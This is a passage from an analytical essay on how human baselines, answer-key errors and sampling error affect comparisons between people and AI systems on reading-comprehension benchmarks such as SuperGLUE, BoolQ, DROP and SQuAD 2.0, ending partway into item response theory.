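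On QuALITY, the majority vote scored only 2.3 points higher than individual workers, so choosing between them affects the human score much less than choosing the time limit.

The last row is the one that matters to an employer and the hardest to fill. LongBench v2's reviewers spent a median of 13.1 minutes on questions about a single legal document, longer than on any other category, and got 53% right. A lawyer advising a client on the same document might take an afternoon, look things up and ask a colleague, so we can't infer the lawyer's score from the reviewers' 53%.

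### What a report of a human score should state

Model developers sometimes claim that a system is "above human average" without saying which humans. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemistry and biology tests, includes a short checklist on human baselines that would prevent this omission and applies equally well to reading tests.

A report should first say how many people took part, how the researchers recruited them, and what qualified them. Lai and colleagues gave their recruitment rule and pay but not the number of workers, and Declerck and colleagues found that such gaps are common in language benchmarks. A job title, such as "experts" in LongBench v2, doesn't tell readers enough about participants' qualifications.

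The second is the people's results, together with any differences between their test and the model's. In LongBench v2, for example, the reviewers opened the original files, while the models got a plain-text version. When a document was too long for a model, Bai and colleagues cut out the middle, so the model sometimes had to answer without seeing all of the evidence. This put the models at a disadvantage, though the three-minute filter also put people at one.

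The third is the instructions, time, tools and incentives the researchers gave people. QuALITY documents these better than the other two benchmarks do. Pang and colleagues published the instructions, the screening test, the bonuses and even the page layout, so readers can tell what caused the 43-point difference.

Under STREAM, a report without a human baseline should explain why and give another point of comparison. For very long documents, that might be the estimated ceiling, which at least can't be mistaken for an actual reader's score.

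LongBench v2's human baseline comes from 24 students and graduates, who answered 53.7% of 503 questions correctly. Each question went to one person, who had the original files and a search tool, earned a flat 25 yuan, and could give up after 15 minutes. The question writers had already revised or withdrawn any question that a reviewer answered correctly in under three minutes.

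## GLUE and SuperGLUE: human baselines built from small samples

The human score for BoolQ, a reading task in SuperGLUE, comes from only 100 of the 3,245 test questions, whereas LongBench v2's human score covers every question. The best systems have beaten the BoolQ score by up to 3.4 points, a gap small enough that it could be due to which 100 questions people happened to get.

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) and its successor, SuperGLUE, are collections of tasks. A system's overall score is its average over the tasks, and systems have passed the human average on both benchmarks.

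### GLUE's human score

GLUE, released in 2018, has nine tasks on single sentences or pairs of sentences, such as deciding whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another. The best average score rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 in May 2019, but there was no consistent human score to compare it with.

In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) produced a human baseline for GLUE using the same method for every task. Crowd workers read short instructions and practised on 20 examples with the correct answers available. Five workers then answered each of 500 random test questions per task, for about $17 an hour. Their majority vote counted as the human answer. The human average was 87.1, which was 3.2 points above BigBird, a BERT variant that was then the best system.

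That lead depended entirely on one small task. WNLI tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to, as in "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of styrofoam." People got 95.9% on 145 questions, while BigBird got 65.1%, no better than always giving the more common answer. This gap added 3.4 points to the human lead in the nine-task average. On the other eight tasks, BigBird averaged 86.2 and people 85.9.

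Researchers soon found a way to generate extra training examples, which raised the best WNLI accuracy to 90.4%. That gain was enough to add 2.8 points to a system's GLUE average. By early July 2019, about six weeks after Nangia and Bowman's comparison, the top GLUE score was 88.4, which was 1.3 points above the human score.

### Learning a task from 20 examples

People did worst at judging whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, with an F1 of 59.5 against 72.7 for BigBird. Nangia and Bowman had trouble writing instructions for this task because they couldn't work out what rule the reference answers followed. The dataset labels "the easiest and cheapest way to lose weight fast" and "the easiest and the fastest ways to lose weight" as the same question. But it labels a question about which European countries offer Indian citizens mostly free university education as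 different from one about which countries offer Indian students free education.

On the Quora task, BERT could learn the labellers' habits from 364,000 examples, while people had only 20. When Nangia and Bowman trained BERT on 500 examples, its F1 fell from 72.1 to 51.2, below the human score.

They also compared scores on only the questions where all five workers agreed. The human lead over BERT grew from 6.6 points to 10.2, which they took as partial evidence that unclear guidelines had held people back. But this comparison favours people, because it drops the questions that people found hard or ambiguous and keeps the ones that only BERT found hard.

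Nangia and Bowman called their human score conservative, and results on the grammar task support this. In an earlier study, linguistics PhD students scored 71.3 on that task, 4.9 points more than Nangia and Bowman's crowd workers.

### A replacement chosen for its gap

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues introduced the replacement in *SuperGLUE* (2019). They released it in May 2019, when systems were already close to people on GLUE, and argued that GLUE had too little room left to measure progress. SuperGLUE has eight scored tasks, three of which test reading comprehension:

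- **BoolQ** has yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia passage. One asks whether Barq's root beer is a Pepsi product, and the passage states that Coca-Cola bottles it.
- **MultiRC** has questions that require combining several sentences. Each question comes with a list of possible answers, and the system has to mark each one true or false.
- **ReCoRD** has news articles, each with a further sentence from which a name is missing. The system has to choose the right name from the article.

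Wang and colleagues received about 30 task proposals. They tested people and BERT on the suitable ones, and dropped those that people needed extensive training to do or that BERT did nearly as well as people. On one excluded task, judging whether sentences are paraphrases, BERT scored 91.9% and people scored 84%.

On SuperGLUE, people initially averaged 89.8 and the best BERT system averaged 71.5. That gap is partly a result of how the team chose the tasks, much as AdversarialQA's gap came from choosing questions that a model had failed. The selection also favours tasks on which a small sample overestimated human performance by chance.

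### Systems pass people on the reading tasks

On 29 December 2020, a single Microsoft model scored 89.9 on SuperGLUE, 0.1 points above the human baseline, according to *DeBERTa* (2020). By 6 January 2021, an ensemble of these models had reached 90.3. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* pointed out that this didn't mean AI had passed people on every task.

The single DeBERTa model was ahead of people on the three reading tasks and behind on the other five. Its largest lead was on MultiRC, where its two scores (F1 and exact match) averaged 75.95 against 66.85 for people. Without MultiRC, people would have been about 1.2 points ahead on average. So one task again decided whether the model or people had the higher overall score, and MultiRC's human score is probably the least reliable of the eight.

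### The 2023 audit

Declerck and colleagues examined SuperGLUE's human scores task by task. By then, the human baseline ranked 8th on the SuperGLUE leaderboard and 23rd on GLUE's. The table covers the three reading tasks and shows the best score among the top five systems on each.

| | BoolQ | MultiRC | ReCoRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Accuracy | F1 | F1 |
| Human score | 89.0 | 81.8 | 91.7 |
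| Best system | 92.4 | 89.6 | 96.4 |
| How people's answers were combined | Majority vote of five | Four people, by vote or average (sources differ) | One person per question |
| Share of the test that people took | 100 of 3,245 questions | All or part (sources differ) | All 10,000 questions |
| Hourly pay | $23.75 | Not reported | $3.60 |

Declerck and colleagues called the difference in test sets the most glaring problem. Systems answered every question, while people answered small samples in most tasks. According to the audit's main text, people answered 100 questions in each of six tasks, but its appendix and *SuperGLUE* both show that they answered all 146 test questions in one of the six, a pronoun task called WSC.

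They also criticize how people's answers were combined into a score and how little the papers report about those people. Most tasks used a majority vote, but WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, averaged individual scores. Reported pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. The papers often omitted the number of participants, their backgrounds or the instructions they received.

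The audit counts systems as ahead of people on six of ten tasks, but one of the six shouldn't count because it is a diagnostic test of gender bias that isn't part of the SuperGLUE average. The best system scored 100 on it for giving the same answer when the pronoun's gender changes. Wang and colleagues warn that a system can get this score by giving one answer to everything. That system may well have done so, since it scored −0.4 on the other diagnostic, where 0 is no better than chance. The best systems were ahead on five of the eight tasks that count toward the average.

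### What 100 BoolQ questions can show

On BoolQ, people got 89 of 100 questions right. If the team had drawn a different 100, the score would probably have been a little higher or lower. The standard error is

√(0.89 × 0.11 / 100) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points.

The 95% interval around 89.0 runs from 82.9 to 95.1, which is 1.96 standard errors, or 6.1 points, on either side. The five best systems scored between 90.5 and 92.4, all well inside it. The systems' scores are much more precise, to within about a point, because they come from 3,245 questions.

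The sample was too small for the comparison people later made with it. If the true human score were 89.0, about 350 questions would have been enough to make a 3.4-point lead statistically significant, so Nangia and Bowman's 500 per task would have sufficed.

BoolQ is one of eight tasks in SuperGLUE, so an uncertainty of 6.1 points in its human score adds about 0.8 points of uncertainty to the human average. That is larger than DeBERTa's lead of 0.1 points and the ensemble's lead of 0.5, before counting the uncertainty in the other seven tasks.

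Better systems can do little to settle the comparison with people on BoolQ. A system would need to score about 95 to be clearly ahead, and the answer key may be too unreliable for any system to score that high. Each stored answer comes from a single annotator. For *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019), three of the paper's authors carefully labeled 110 questions, and the stored answers matched theirs on 90%. Of the 11 mismatches, six were debatable, and in the other five the annotator had misunderstood the passage. The abstract presents this 90% as human accuracy, but it is equally an estimate of what a careful reader would score against the key.

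A later check suggests a slightly higher ceiling. In *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021), a majority of annotators reversed the original answer on 6.5% of a sample of BoolQ questions. Both samples are small, but they put the ceiling in the low 90s, about where the best systems score. Both the people and the systems may well have been reading BoolQ's passages nearly as well as the test can measure.

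### Faults that lower the human score

Declerck and colleagues list the small samples among the factors that favor systems over people. I think this is a mistake, because a random sample is as likely to be too easy as too hard. A small one makes the human score less precise without biasing it. Several of the other factors they list do put people at a disadvantage.

The clearest problem is faulty reference answers. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as "an effective and perfectly acceptable substitute to shampoo", but the reference answer is "yes" when the question asks whether it's bad to wash your hair with shower gel. In MultiRC, "Mass of the object" is labeled a correct answer to a question about what affects motion, while "The object's mass" is labeled incorrect. Another MultiRC question asks how old an art collector was when he died. The passage gives his age as 81, but "At the age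 of 81" and "80 years old" are labeled correct and "81" is labeled incorrect.

Systems can sometimes learn the pattern behind errors like these. In CommitmentBank, a task about what speakers believe, the statement "I don't think they should abolish it" counts as evidence that they should not. Declerck and colleagues object that failing to believe something doesn't make it false. A system trained on the dataset can learn that "I don't think" usually goes with the answer "false".

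The audit shows through examples that the answer keys contain errors, but it doesn't estimate how common they are, and it mainly covered tasks where people had done suspiciously badly. We need random samples, like the two for BoolQ, to know how much the errors matter.

People also had much less practice than models. SuperGLUE's workers could try up to 30 examples before starting, whereas models could train on 9,427 questions for BoolQ and about 101,000 for ReCoRD. This puts people at a disadvantage if a task has odd conventions, but it should matter less for an ordinary yes-or-no question about a paragraph, which most adults already know how to answer.

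Low pay is a more doubtful explanation. Declerck and colleagues suggest that $3.60 an hour could be one reason people did so much worse than systems on ReCoRD. But Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) report that figure for the workers who checked the questions, and don't give a separate one for the workers who supplied the human score. When they examined the questions people had missed, they found that people had usually narrowed down the possible names but couldn't settle on one. Higher pay wouldn't have helped much with the many questions where two names fitted equally well unless the reader had specific background knowledge.

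### Faults that raise the human score

A majority vote of five people usually beats a typical member of the group. Suppose that each worker independently gets 80% of questions right. The vote is correct if at least three of the five are, which happens with probability

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 94.2%.

So a group of people who each score 80 could appear on the leaderboard as a single human score of 94. Similarly, BoolQ's 89.0 could come from workers who individually got only about 74% right.

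The real advantage is surely smaller, because people tend to miss the same questions, especially when the answer key is wrong. On QuALITY, voting added only 2.3 points. But even that is comparable to many of the gaps on SuperGLUE. The single DeBERTa model, for example, beat the five-person vote on BoolQ by 1.4 points, and would probably have beaten an average worker by more.

As on SQuAD 2.0, a vote among annotators is a sensible way to estimate the highest achievable score, but comparing that score with one system's and calling the result human against machine is misleading.

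SuperGLUE also limited the main test to workers who scored at or above the median in training. This is a sensible way to keep out careless workers, but it means that the human score describes the better half of the people who tried the task.

The way questions are selected can also favour people. Zhang and colleagues generated ReCoRD's questions automatically from news articles, and workers could answer only about half of them correctly. For the test set, the researchers kept only questions that two workers had answered correctly, then used a third worker's answers to calculate the human score. Some filtering was necessary because many of the discarded questions were presumably faulty, but it also removed sound questions that people found difficult. Including those would have lowered the human F1 of 91.7.

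### Two scores that are hard to interpret

MultiRC has the largest gap of the three reading tasks, 7.8 points, and the sources disagree about how its human score was measured. Declerck and colleagues say that four native speakers took the whole test and that a majority vote decided each answer. But Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2018), who introduced the dataset in *Looking Beyond the Surface*, say they averaged four people's decisions on a subset of the data. Wang and colleagues also say the human score comes from only part of SuperGLUE's MultiRC test set.

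The difference matters because four people can split two to two on whether an option is true. The score then depends on how the researchers broke the tie, which Khashabi and colleagues don't explain.

MultiRC's second measure, exact match, is especially sensitive to errors in the answer key because it gives credit only if the reader judges every option for a question correctly. People did so 51.9% of the time. Questions have 5.4 options on average, so if 10% of the labels were wrong at random, a perfect reader would get credit on only about 56% of questions. Nobody seems to have measured the real error rate, but if contradictory labels like those for the art collector's age are common, we would expect a low human score.

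WiC's human score of 80.0 is the average of four people who each answered 100 questions and scored between 79 and 82. Declerck and colleagues asked 25 participants at a Danish language-technology conference to judge six WiC examples. One example paired "I tried to make a call, but the line was dead" with "A dedicated line". Fourteen participants thought "line" had different meanings, while 11 agreed with the dataset that the meanings were the same. This suggests that much of the 20% people got wrong on WiC comes from unclear boundaries between word meanings rather than poor reading.

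### Were the systems ahead?

The audit concludes that there is no real evidence for superhuman language models, but it also says explicitly that it can't claim people were still better. I agree that the overall comparison was undecided, though this varies by task.

On BoolQ, the sample of 100 is too small to show whether humans or models were ahead. On MultiRC, the gap is large, but the answer key and the human score are both too unreliable to support much of a conclusion.

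ReCoRD gives the strongest evidence that systems beat the human baseline. Humans and systems both answered all 10,000 questions, so the human score is uncertain by only about half a point due to chance. The best system scored 4.7 points higher. It was clearly better than one crowd worker at filling in the missing name, on questions that two other workers had already found answerable. It is unknown whether it was better than a careful reader or a vote of five workers.

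The same uncertainty applies to the tasks where people were ahead. On COPA, a task about causes and effects, people got 100 out of 100 and the best system got 99.4% on the full test of 500. People with a true accuracy of 98% would still get a perfect score on 100 questions about 13% of the time. On WSC, the best system missed two of 146 questions and people missed none. On WiC, people's lead of 2.3 points is well within the sampling error for the 300 questions they answered.

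Declerck and colleagues were less cautious about ChatGPT, which they set aside because its performance was "still far from human-level". But the BoolQ score they cite, 86.8, is only 2.2 points below the human score and also within the human interval. ChatGPT's COPA score of 58.0 is too low to be explained by chance, but the BoolQ results don't show that it was worse than people, just as they don't show that the specialised systems were better.

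### A different average

Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, reached the stronger conclusion that people still ranked first on both GLUE and SuperGLUE. They argued that benchmarks shouldn't use the ordinary average, and tried the geometric and harmonic means, which penalise very low scores more. On SuperGLUE, people had a geometric mean of 88.7 and the DeBERTa ensemble had 87.6.

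However, the order changed because Shavrina and Malykh also included SuperGLUE's two diagnostic tests, not because they used a new kind of average. The official score leaves out these tests, on which people did much better than DeBERTa. With them included, people lead even on the ordinary average, by 89.4 to 88.3. On the eight official tasks alone, DeBERTa leads by 89.9 to 89.1 on the geometric mean, a bigger lead than it has on the ordinary average.

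The GLUE result seems to have a similar cause. Calculated from the published task scores, the geometric mean over GLUE's nine tasks is about 90 for DeBERTa and about 86 for humans. Shavrina and Malykh report 86.3 for DeBERTa, which is only possible if they included another, much lower score, presumably from GLUE's diagnostic test.

The diagnostics may be worth counting because they test things like negation that systems found difficult. But that is an argument about which tasks to include, and the human score on SuperGLUE's diagnostics also comes from samples of 100 questions.

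### Cheaper ways to settle it

Some of these problems would be inexpensive to fix. Declerck and colleagues recommend publishing each person's answers, so that anyone can calculate both the average score and the majority-vote score. For BoolQ, the organisers could also report how systems did on the same 100 questions that people answered. The comparison would then no longer depend on whether people got an easy sample, although 100 questions would still be too few to detect a small difference. Asking five people to answer another 400 questions would help more, and doing it once would improve the comparison with every system on the leaderboard.

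## CNN/Daily Mail, DROP and relabelled test sets: when the remaining errors are in the answer key

Good readers and good systems both lose marks when the answer key is wrong, so testing more people wouldn't fix the faulty reference answers in BoolQ and MultiRC. Someone has to read the questions and check the answers to find the highest achievable score. Three researchers did this in 2016 for CNN/Daily Mail, an early reading benchmark with no formal human baseline, and concluded that systems were already close to that score.

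### A hundred CNN questions

CNN and the Daily Mail summarise their articles in a few bullet points. In 2015, researchers at DeepMind turned these into questions by removing a name from a bullet point, so that a system had to work out the missing name from the article. This gave them more than 1.2 million training questions without writing any by hand.

A system might have filled some gaps from general knowledge, so software replaced the names with numbered markers such as "entity14". The software was supposed to give each person, place or organisation the same number throughout an article, but it made mistakes.

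Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, read 100 randomly chosen CNN questions and sorted them by what answering each one required. They also reported how many their neural network got right.

| What the question required | Questions | Network's correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the exact words around the gap | 13 | 13 |
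| Recognising a paraphrase of one sentence | 41 | 39 |
| Inferring the name from a partial clue | 19 | 17 |
| Combining several sentences | 2 | 1 |
| Unanswerable because the software misnumbered a name | 8 | 3 |
| Ambiguous, or too hard for people | 17 | 1 |

Chen and colleagues thought the last two groups, a quarter of the sample, would keep systems from scoring much above 75%. Their network got 70 of the other 75 questions right. It scored 73.6% on the full CNN test, and an ensemble of five scored 77.6%, so the researchers saw little room for improvement.

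A system could get near this ceiling without being able to follow a whole news article, because only two of the 100 questions took more than one sentence of the article to answer. A much simpler program scored 67.9% on the full test by relying mainly on how often each name appeared and whether the words next to it matched those next to the gap.

The 75% figure is rough because it comes from a sample of 100, so the true share of unanswerable questions could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%. The people who judged the questions had also built the systems, and some of the questions they gave up on may have been answerable. In their example of a misnumbered name, the bullet point says that a "disgusted" rapper cancelled a show for entity280, while the article says that a hip-hop star, entity246, cancelled a show for entity249. The software had given one organisation two numbers, but a careful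 reader would probably still choose entity246.

### DROP's arithmetic questions

Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) created DROP ("Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs") because they wanted questions that a system couldn't answer by finding one matching sentence. Its 96,567 questions require readers to add, subtract, count, sort or compare things in a passage. Most of the passages are history articles or reports of American football games, because these contain many numbers.

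In one passage, a painting sold for $16.3 million, above its high estimate of $12 million. The question asks for the difference, which is $4.3 million. BiDAF, a 2016 system, answered "$16.3 million". Crowd workers could submit only questions that BiDAF got wrong.

DROP's scoring follows SQuAD's, except that F1 is 0 if the numbers don't match. Without this rule, "11 yards" would get half marks when the answer was "12 yards".

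Dua and colleagues also avoided the flaw in SQuAD 1.1's human score. They answered 560 test questions themselves and scored their answers against all the references, as they did for systems. They got 94.1 on exact match and 96.4 on F1, while their best model got 47.0 on F1. Like the practised readers' score on SQuAD, theirs is a better estimate of the ceiling than of how well ordinary readers would do. With 560 questions, the sampling error on the exact-match score is about 2 points either way.

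### How a correct answer scored zero

In autumn 2023 Hugging Face added DROP to its *Open LLM Leaderboard*, a public ranking of AI models. Most models got an F1 below 10 out of 100, including many that did well on the leaderboard's other benchmarks.

The leaderboard showed each model some worked examples before the real question. Many models answered the question and then continued the pattern by making up another passage. In one case the correct answer was 10. The model wrote "10", left a blank line and went on with "Passage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360". The scoring script processed this as follows:

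1. It split the response at spaces and hyphens. Line breaks didn't count, so "10" and "Passage:" stayed together as one piece.
2. It removed punctuation, including the colon.
3. It converted every number to a decimal. The reference answer became "10.0" and the year became "2011.0". The piece that contained both "10" and "Passage" wasn't a number, so the script left it alone.
4. It tidied up the line breaks, which finally separated "10" from "passage".
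5. It compared the words in the response with the reference. The response contained "10" and the reference was "10.0", so nothing matched and the F1 was 0.

Fixing the number conversion would have raised this F1 only to 0.25, because the response still contained six other words and numbers.

The leaderboard also treated a full stop as the end of a response. This cut "12.25" down to "12", and none of the five models examined closely got any decimal answer right. When a model went on to make up another passage after its answer, the response didn't end until the first full stop in that passage. Better models tended to copy the format of the examples more faithfully, so they often scored worse.

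When Hugging Face cut the stored responses at the first line break instead, the DROP scores agreed well with models' results on other tests. But this couldn't restore the missing decimals, and a full fix would have required rerunning more than half of the examples. The code closely followed DROP's official script, so that script would need revising too. Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard until a new version was available.

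On Hugging Face's discussion page *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023), a user had reported the same fault in an answer from the model Mistral 7B. A reply from 30 November 2023 said that this fault wasn't the only problem with DROP's scoring.

The fault was easy to notice because the scores were implausibly low. If it had lowered every model's score by two points, people might well have attributed the drop to the models.

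### DROP scores since then

Other developers kept using DROP. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives F1 scores of 91.6 for DeepSeek-V3, 88.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 83.7 for GPT-4o. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares three of DeepSeek's newer base models, which haven't yet been trained as chatbots. They score 88.2, 88.6 and 88.7 after seeing one worked example. These scores aren't comparable with the 2024 ones, which are for chat models that saw three examples.

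The three newer models score almost the same on DROP, although they differ a great deal on other tests. On a set of short factual questions, for example, they score 28.3, 30.1 and 55.2. Whether DROP is saturated or has only stagnated depends on the ceiling. The dataset's creators scored an F1 of 96.4, almost 8 points above these models. The models could close that gap if their errors came from misreading the passages, but a later audit suggests that most of the errors on DROP have another cause.

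### Cleaning old test sets

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from 15 older benchmarks to find out whether the last few errors on a "saturated" test come from the test or from the models. Three of the benchmarks, SQuAD 2.0, DROP and HotpotQA, test reading comprehension. HotpotQA's questions require combining facts from different Wikipedia articles.

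They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. If a question was sound but its stored answer was wrong, they corrected the answer. They removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise badly written. They also listed alternative correct answers, such as "Salma Hayek" where the dataset had only "Salma Hayek Pinault". The table shows the results for the reading sets, including the errors of the 24 models they tested.

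| | HotpotQA | SQuAD 2.0 | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions sampled | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Removed as badly written | 66 | 86 | 41 |
| Stored answer corrected | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Questions left | 184 | 164 | 209 |
| Share of models' original errors blamed on the benchmark | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| Average errors per model on the clean questions | 2.3 | 9.9 | 6.6 |
| Fewest errors by any model on the clean questions | 0 | 3 | 0 |

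Only about 2% of the 750 questions had wrong stored answers. One was a HotpotQA question about which river a large African bovine bathes in at a wildlife reserve, where the answer given is "Buffalo".

Badly written questions were far more common, at 26%. According to Vendrow and colleagues, the main problem was open-ended questions with too many acceptable answers to list. SQuAD 2.0 lost the most questions, and some of its unanswerable ones were ambiguous or made no sense. One crowd worker produced "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" by changing "is" to "isn't" in an existing question.

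The removed questions lower the ceiling less than you might expect from their number, because a badly written question often has an answer that most readers would give, or that someone familiar with the dataset would expect. The crowd workers who checked DROP's development and test questions marked only 0.7% as invalid, while Vendrow and colleagues removed 16% of their sample. Dua and colleagues could hardly have scored 96.4 if they had lost marks on all such questions.

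Systems can also learn what a dataset expects. The 24 models missed an average of 56 of the 250 original SQuAD 2.0 questions, scoring about 78%, even though the language model grading them accepted answers worded differently from the reference. The best specialised system reached 90.9% on exact match in 2021. The questions were different and some of the 24 models were weak, but training on SQuAD 2.0 probably also helped the specialised system. From enough examples, a system can learn that a question as odd as the one about Bahrain usually has no answer.

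The shares of errors blamed on the benchmark are probably a little too high, because they include every error on a removed question, and a model can misread a passage even when the question is bad. On SQuAD 2.0, the models got 6% of the clean questions wrong. If they misread the passage equally often on the 86 removed questions, about 5 more errors per model would be the model's own fault, and the benchmark's share would fall from 82% to about 73%.

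### What models still got wrong

The clean questions exposed some real weaknesses. One DROP question asks "What happened second: Russians blocked Azov or Treaty of Constantinople?" Nine models chose the blockade, although several of them had just written that it happened first.

Vendrow and colleagues then made 100 new questions of this kind, with the later event listed first in half of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Small got more than 85% wrong, whereas guessing would get 50% wrong. These models had done tolerably or better on DROP as a whole, so a reader of the leaderboard would have had no reason to suspect this weakness, and would have missed it by attributing the remaining errors to label noise.

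OpenAI's o1, at its highest reasoning setting, made no errors on the 184 HotpotQA questions or the 209 DROP questions, and five on SQuAD 2.0. A perfect score on 209 questions doesn't rule out a small error rate, because a model with a true error rate of 1.4% would still get one about 5% of the time. The models tested date from January 2025 or earlier, so the leading models of late 2026 may no longer make these particular errors.

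Some of the remaining errors are debatable. A SQuAD 2.0 passage says that contractors must have utility lines marked before digging a foundation, so that the lines aren't damaged. The question is "What does digging a foundation prevent damage to?" Strictly, this has no answer, because digging could cause the damage that marking the lines prevents. Twenty of the 24 models gave the utility lines as the answer. Those answers may be misreadings, or they may correct for an apparent slip in the question, as a helpful person might.

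### How a worse reader can rank first

Wrong answers in the key can also change how systems rank. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong reference answers.

| | Perfect reader | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the 950 sound questions | 950 | 940 | 920 |
| Matches with the 50 wrong reference answers | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Score | 95.0 | 94.0 | 95.0 |
| Score with a corrected key | 100.0 | 99.0 | 94.0 |

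System B scores one point higher than A and ties with the perfect reader, although it gets three times as many sound questions wrong as A does. In the last row, which uses the corrected key, B trails A by five points. This assumes that A correctly answers all 50 of the other questions and that B correctly answers the 20 on which it disagreed with the original key.

More generally, if *e* is the share of wrong reference answers, *a* is a system's accuracy on the sound questions and *r* is how often it reproduces the wrong answers, then

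score = (1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *r*

A gains 2 points in the first term by reading better, while B gains 0.05 × 0.6 = 3 points in the second by agreeing with the mistakes.

A system can match errors in the answer key without copying them. Two of the wrong answers in DROP involve counting days. In one passage, a battle ends on 29 September and executions follow on 10 October, 11 days later, but the stored answer is 12. In the other, a trade fair runs from 17 to 22 November, which is six days, but the stored answer is 5. A careful reader answers 11 and 6 and gets no marks, while a system that always subtracts the first date from the second answers 11 and 5 and gets a mark for the 5.

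Training can have the same effect if the training data contains similar mistakes. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes something like this in tests that ask systems to identify which meaning a word has in a sentence. Once systems pass 90% on these tests, label noise determines the ranking. Leading language models gained ten points from successive corrections to the test labels, whereas older systems trained on hand-labelled text gained barely one from the paper's own corrections. The older systems had learned from noisy labels. When the researchers had a language model relabel the training data and changed nothing else, those systems improved by several points on test sets that the relabelling hadn't touched.

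Other audits have also found changes in rankings. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) examined two benchmarks for turning questions into database queries. More than half of the examples had errors, and correcting them significantly changed both the systems' scores and their ranking. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) cites a 2021 audit of ten test sets, which found that label errors could change which model came out ahead.

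If 2.4% of DROP's reference answers are wrong, as in the sample of 250, correcting them could shift the gap between two systems by up to 4.8 points, because a system that matched a wrong answer loses a mark and one that gave the right answer gains one. The shift would usually be much smaller. For example, it would be 1.4 points if one system reproduced 30% of the wrong answers and got the rest of those questions right, while the other got them all right. That isn't enough to put a poor model above a good one, and the more capable models did generally make fewer errors on the cleaned test sets. But it is more than the half-point range among the three DeepSeek base models.

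The last few points on a leaderboard are hard to interpret because a one-point lead may come from better reading, better knowledge of patterns in the dataset, or luck. A larger test reduces only the effect of luck. If System A and System B took a test of 100,000 questions with the same share of faults, B would still come first, and the result would look much more certain.

A score above the ceiling is easier to interpret, because the system must have matched some of the wrong answers. The organisers could check this by comparing systems on the disputed questions alone, where a high score is a bad sign.

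### Errors and preferences of the relabellers

One objection to relying on a corrected answer key is that the people who write it also make mistakes and have their own views about what counts as a good question.

Experts who relabel test sets also make mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their mathematics questions with MMLU-Redux, another team's relabelled version of the same test. The two keys differed on one question, where an expert on the other team had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. That is very good agreement, but it would probably be lower on reading questions, because mathematics questions usually have a single right answer.

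The cleaned reading sets also needed further work. A revision history on Hugging Face shows an update to all three, and their download page, Madry Lab's *platinum-bench* (2025), lists another update to DROP dated 26 February 2025, the month the paper came out.

Their method of finding errors is also one-sided. They check the questions that models get wrong, which is efficient because wrong keys are concentrated there. *Hard or Mislabeled?* reports this concentration for image tests, and a stronger target model can cause the same problem in AdversarialQA. But the method misses any wrong key that every model reproduces. If System A is one of the models, its answers differ from all 50 wrong keys, so the relabellers will check each of them. If all the models are like System B and make the same mistakes, 30 wrong keys will survive.

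Relabellers who see the models' answers may also be too easily persuaded by them. A plausible answer from a leading model could lead them to judge a sound question ambiguous, or to add that answer to the list of correct ones. Either decision would raise models' scores.

The objection is much weaker against corrections than against removals. Most of the 16 corrections in the reading sets are ones anyone can check, such as the number of days from 29 September to 10 October. The people who wrote DROP's original answers had about two and a half minutes to write and answer each question, so there is no reason to trust their count over a later check.

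The 193 removals involve more judgement. One of the removed SQuAD 2.0 questions is "What did the Edict do for Huguenots in France?" The passage explains that the edict gave Protestants equality with Catholics under the throne and some religious and political freedom. A history teacher might well ask this question, and it's a bad one only for a program that has to compare the response with a list of stored answers. Removing such questions makes the scores more reliable but the test narrower, because the remaining questions have short, definite answers.

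Removing faulty questions also makes it harder to compare scores before and after cleaning. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of six physics benchmarks, which attributed 63% of the error cases examined to faults in the benchmarks. After the audit, leading models scored close to 90% on all but one of them. But the corrected scores for four of the benchmarks exclude the faulty questions, so part of the rise could be because the remaining questions are easier. The same caveat applies to SQuAD 2.0, which lost a third of its sample.

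I think relabelling is still worth doing, because the existing key is known to be worse. Relabellers could answer each question before seeing the models' answers, and a second person could relabel some of the questions to measure how often two careful people disagree. They could also check a random sample of the questions that no model missed, to estimate how many mistakes the key still shares with the models.

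Researchers should publish the original and corrected scores together, on the same questions where possible. They should also keep the removed questions available, with a reason for each removal, so that anyone who disagrees with a removal can restore the question.

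## Measuring saturation from scores: item response theory and the 60-benchmark study

Relabelling a test set shows where its ceiling is, but someone has to read the questions. Two other methods take less work because they use only scores. Item response theory uses a record of which systems got which questions right. A newer "saturation index" uses only the top five scores and the number of questions. In 2026 Akhtar and colleagues used it to classify 29 of 60 well-known benchmarks as highly saturated, but that count depends heavily on one setting in their formula.

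### How much a question reveals

Item response theory comes from educational testing. *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016) applied it to natural language processing, using a task where a system judges whether one sentence follows from another.

The theory gives each system an ability, θ, and each question (or "item") a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a. In the two-parameter version, the chance that the system answers correctly is

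p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

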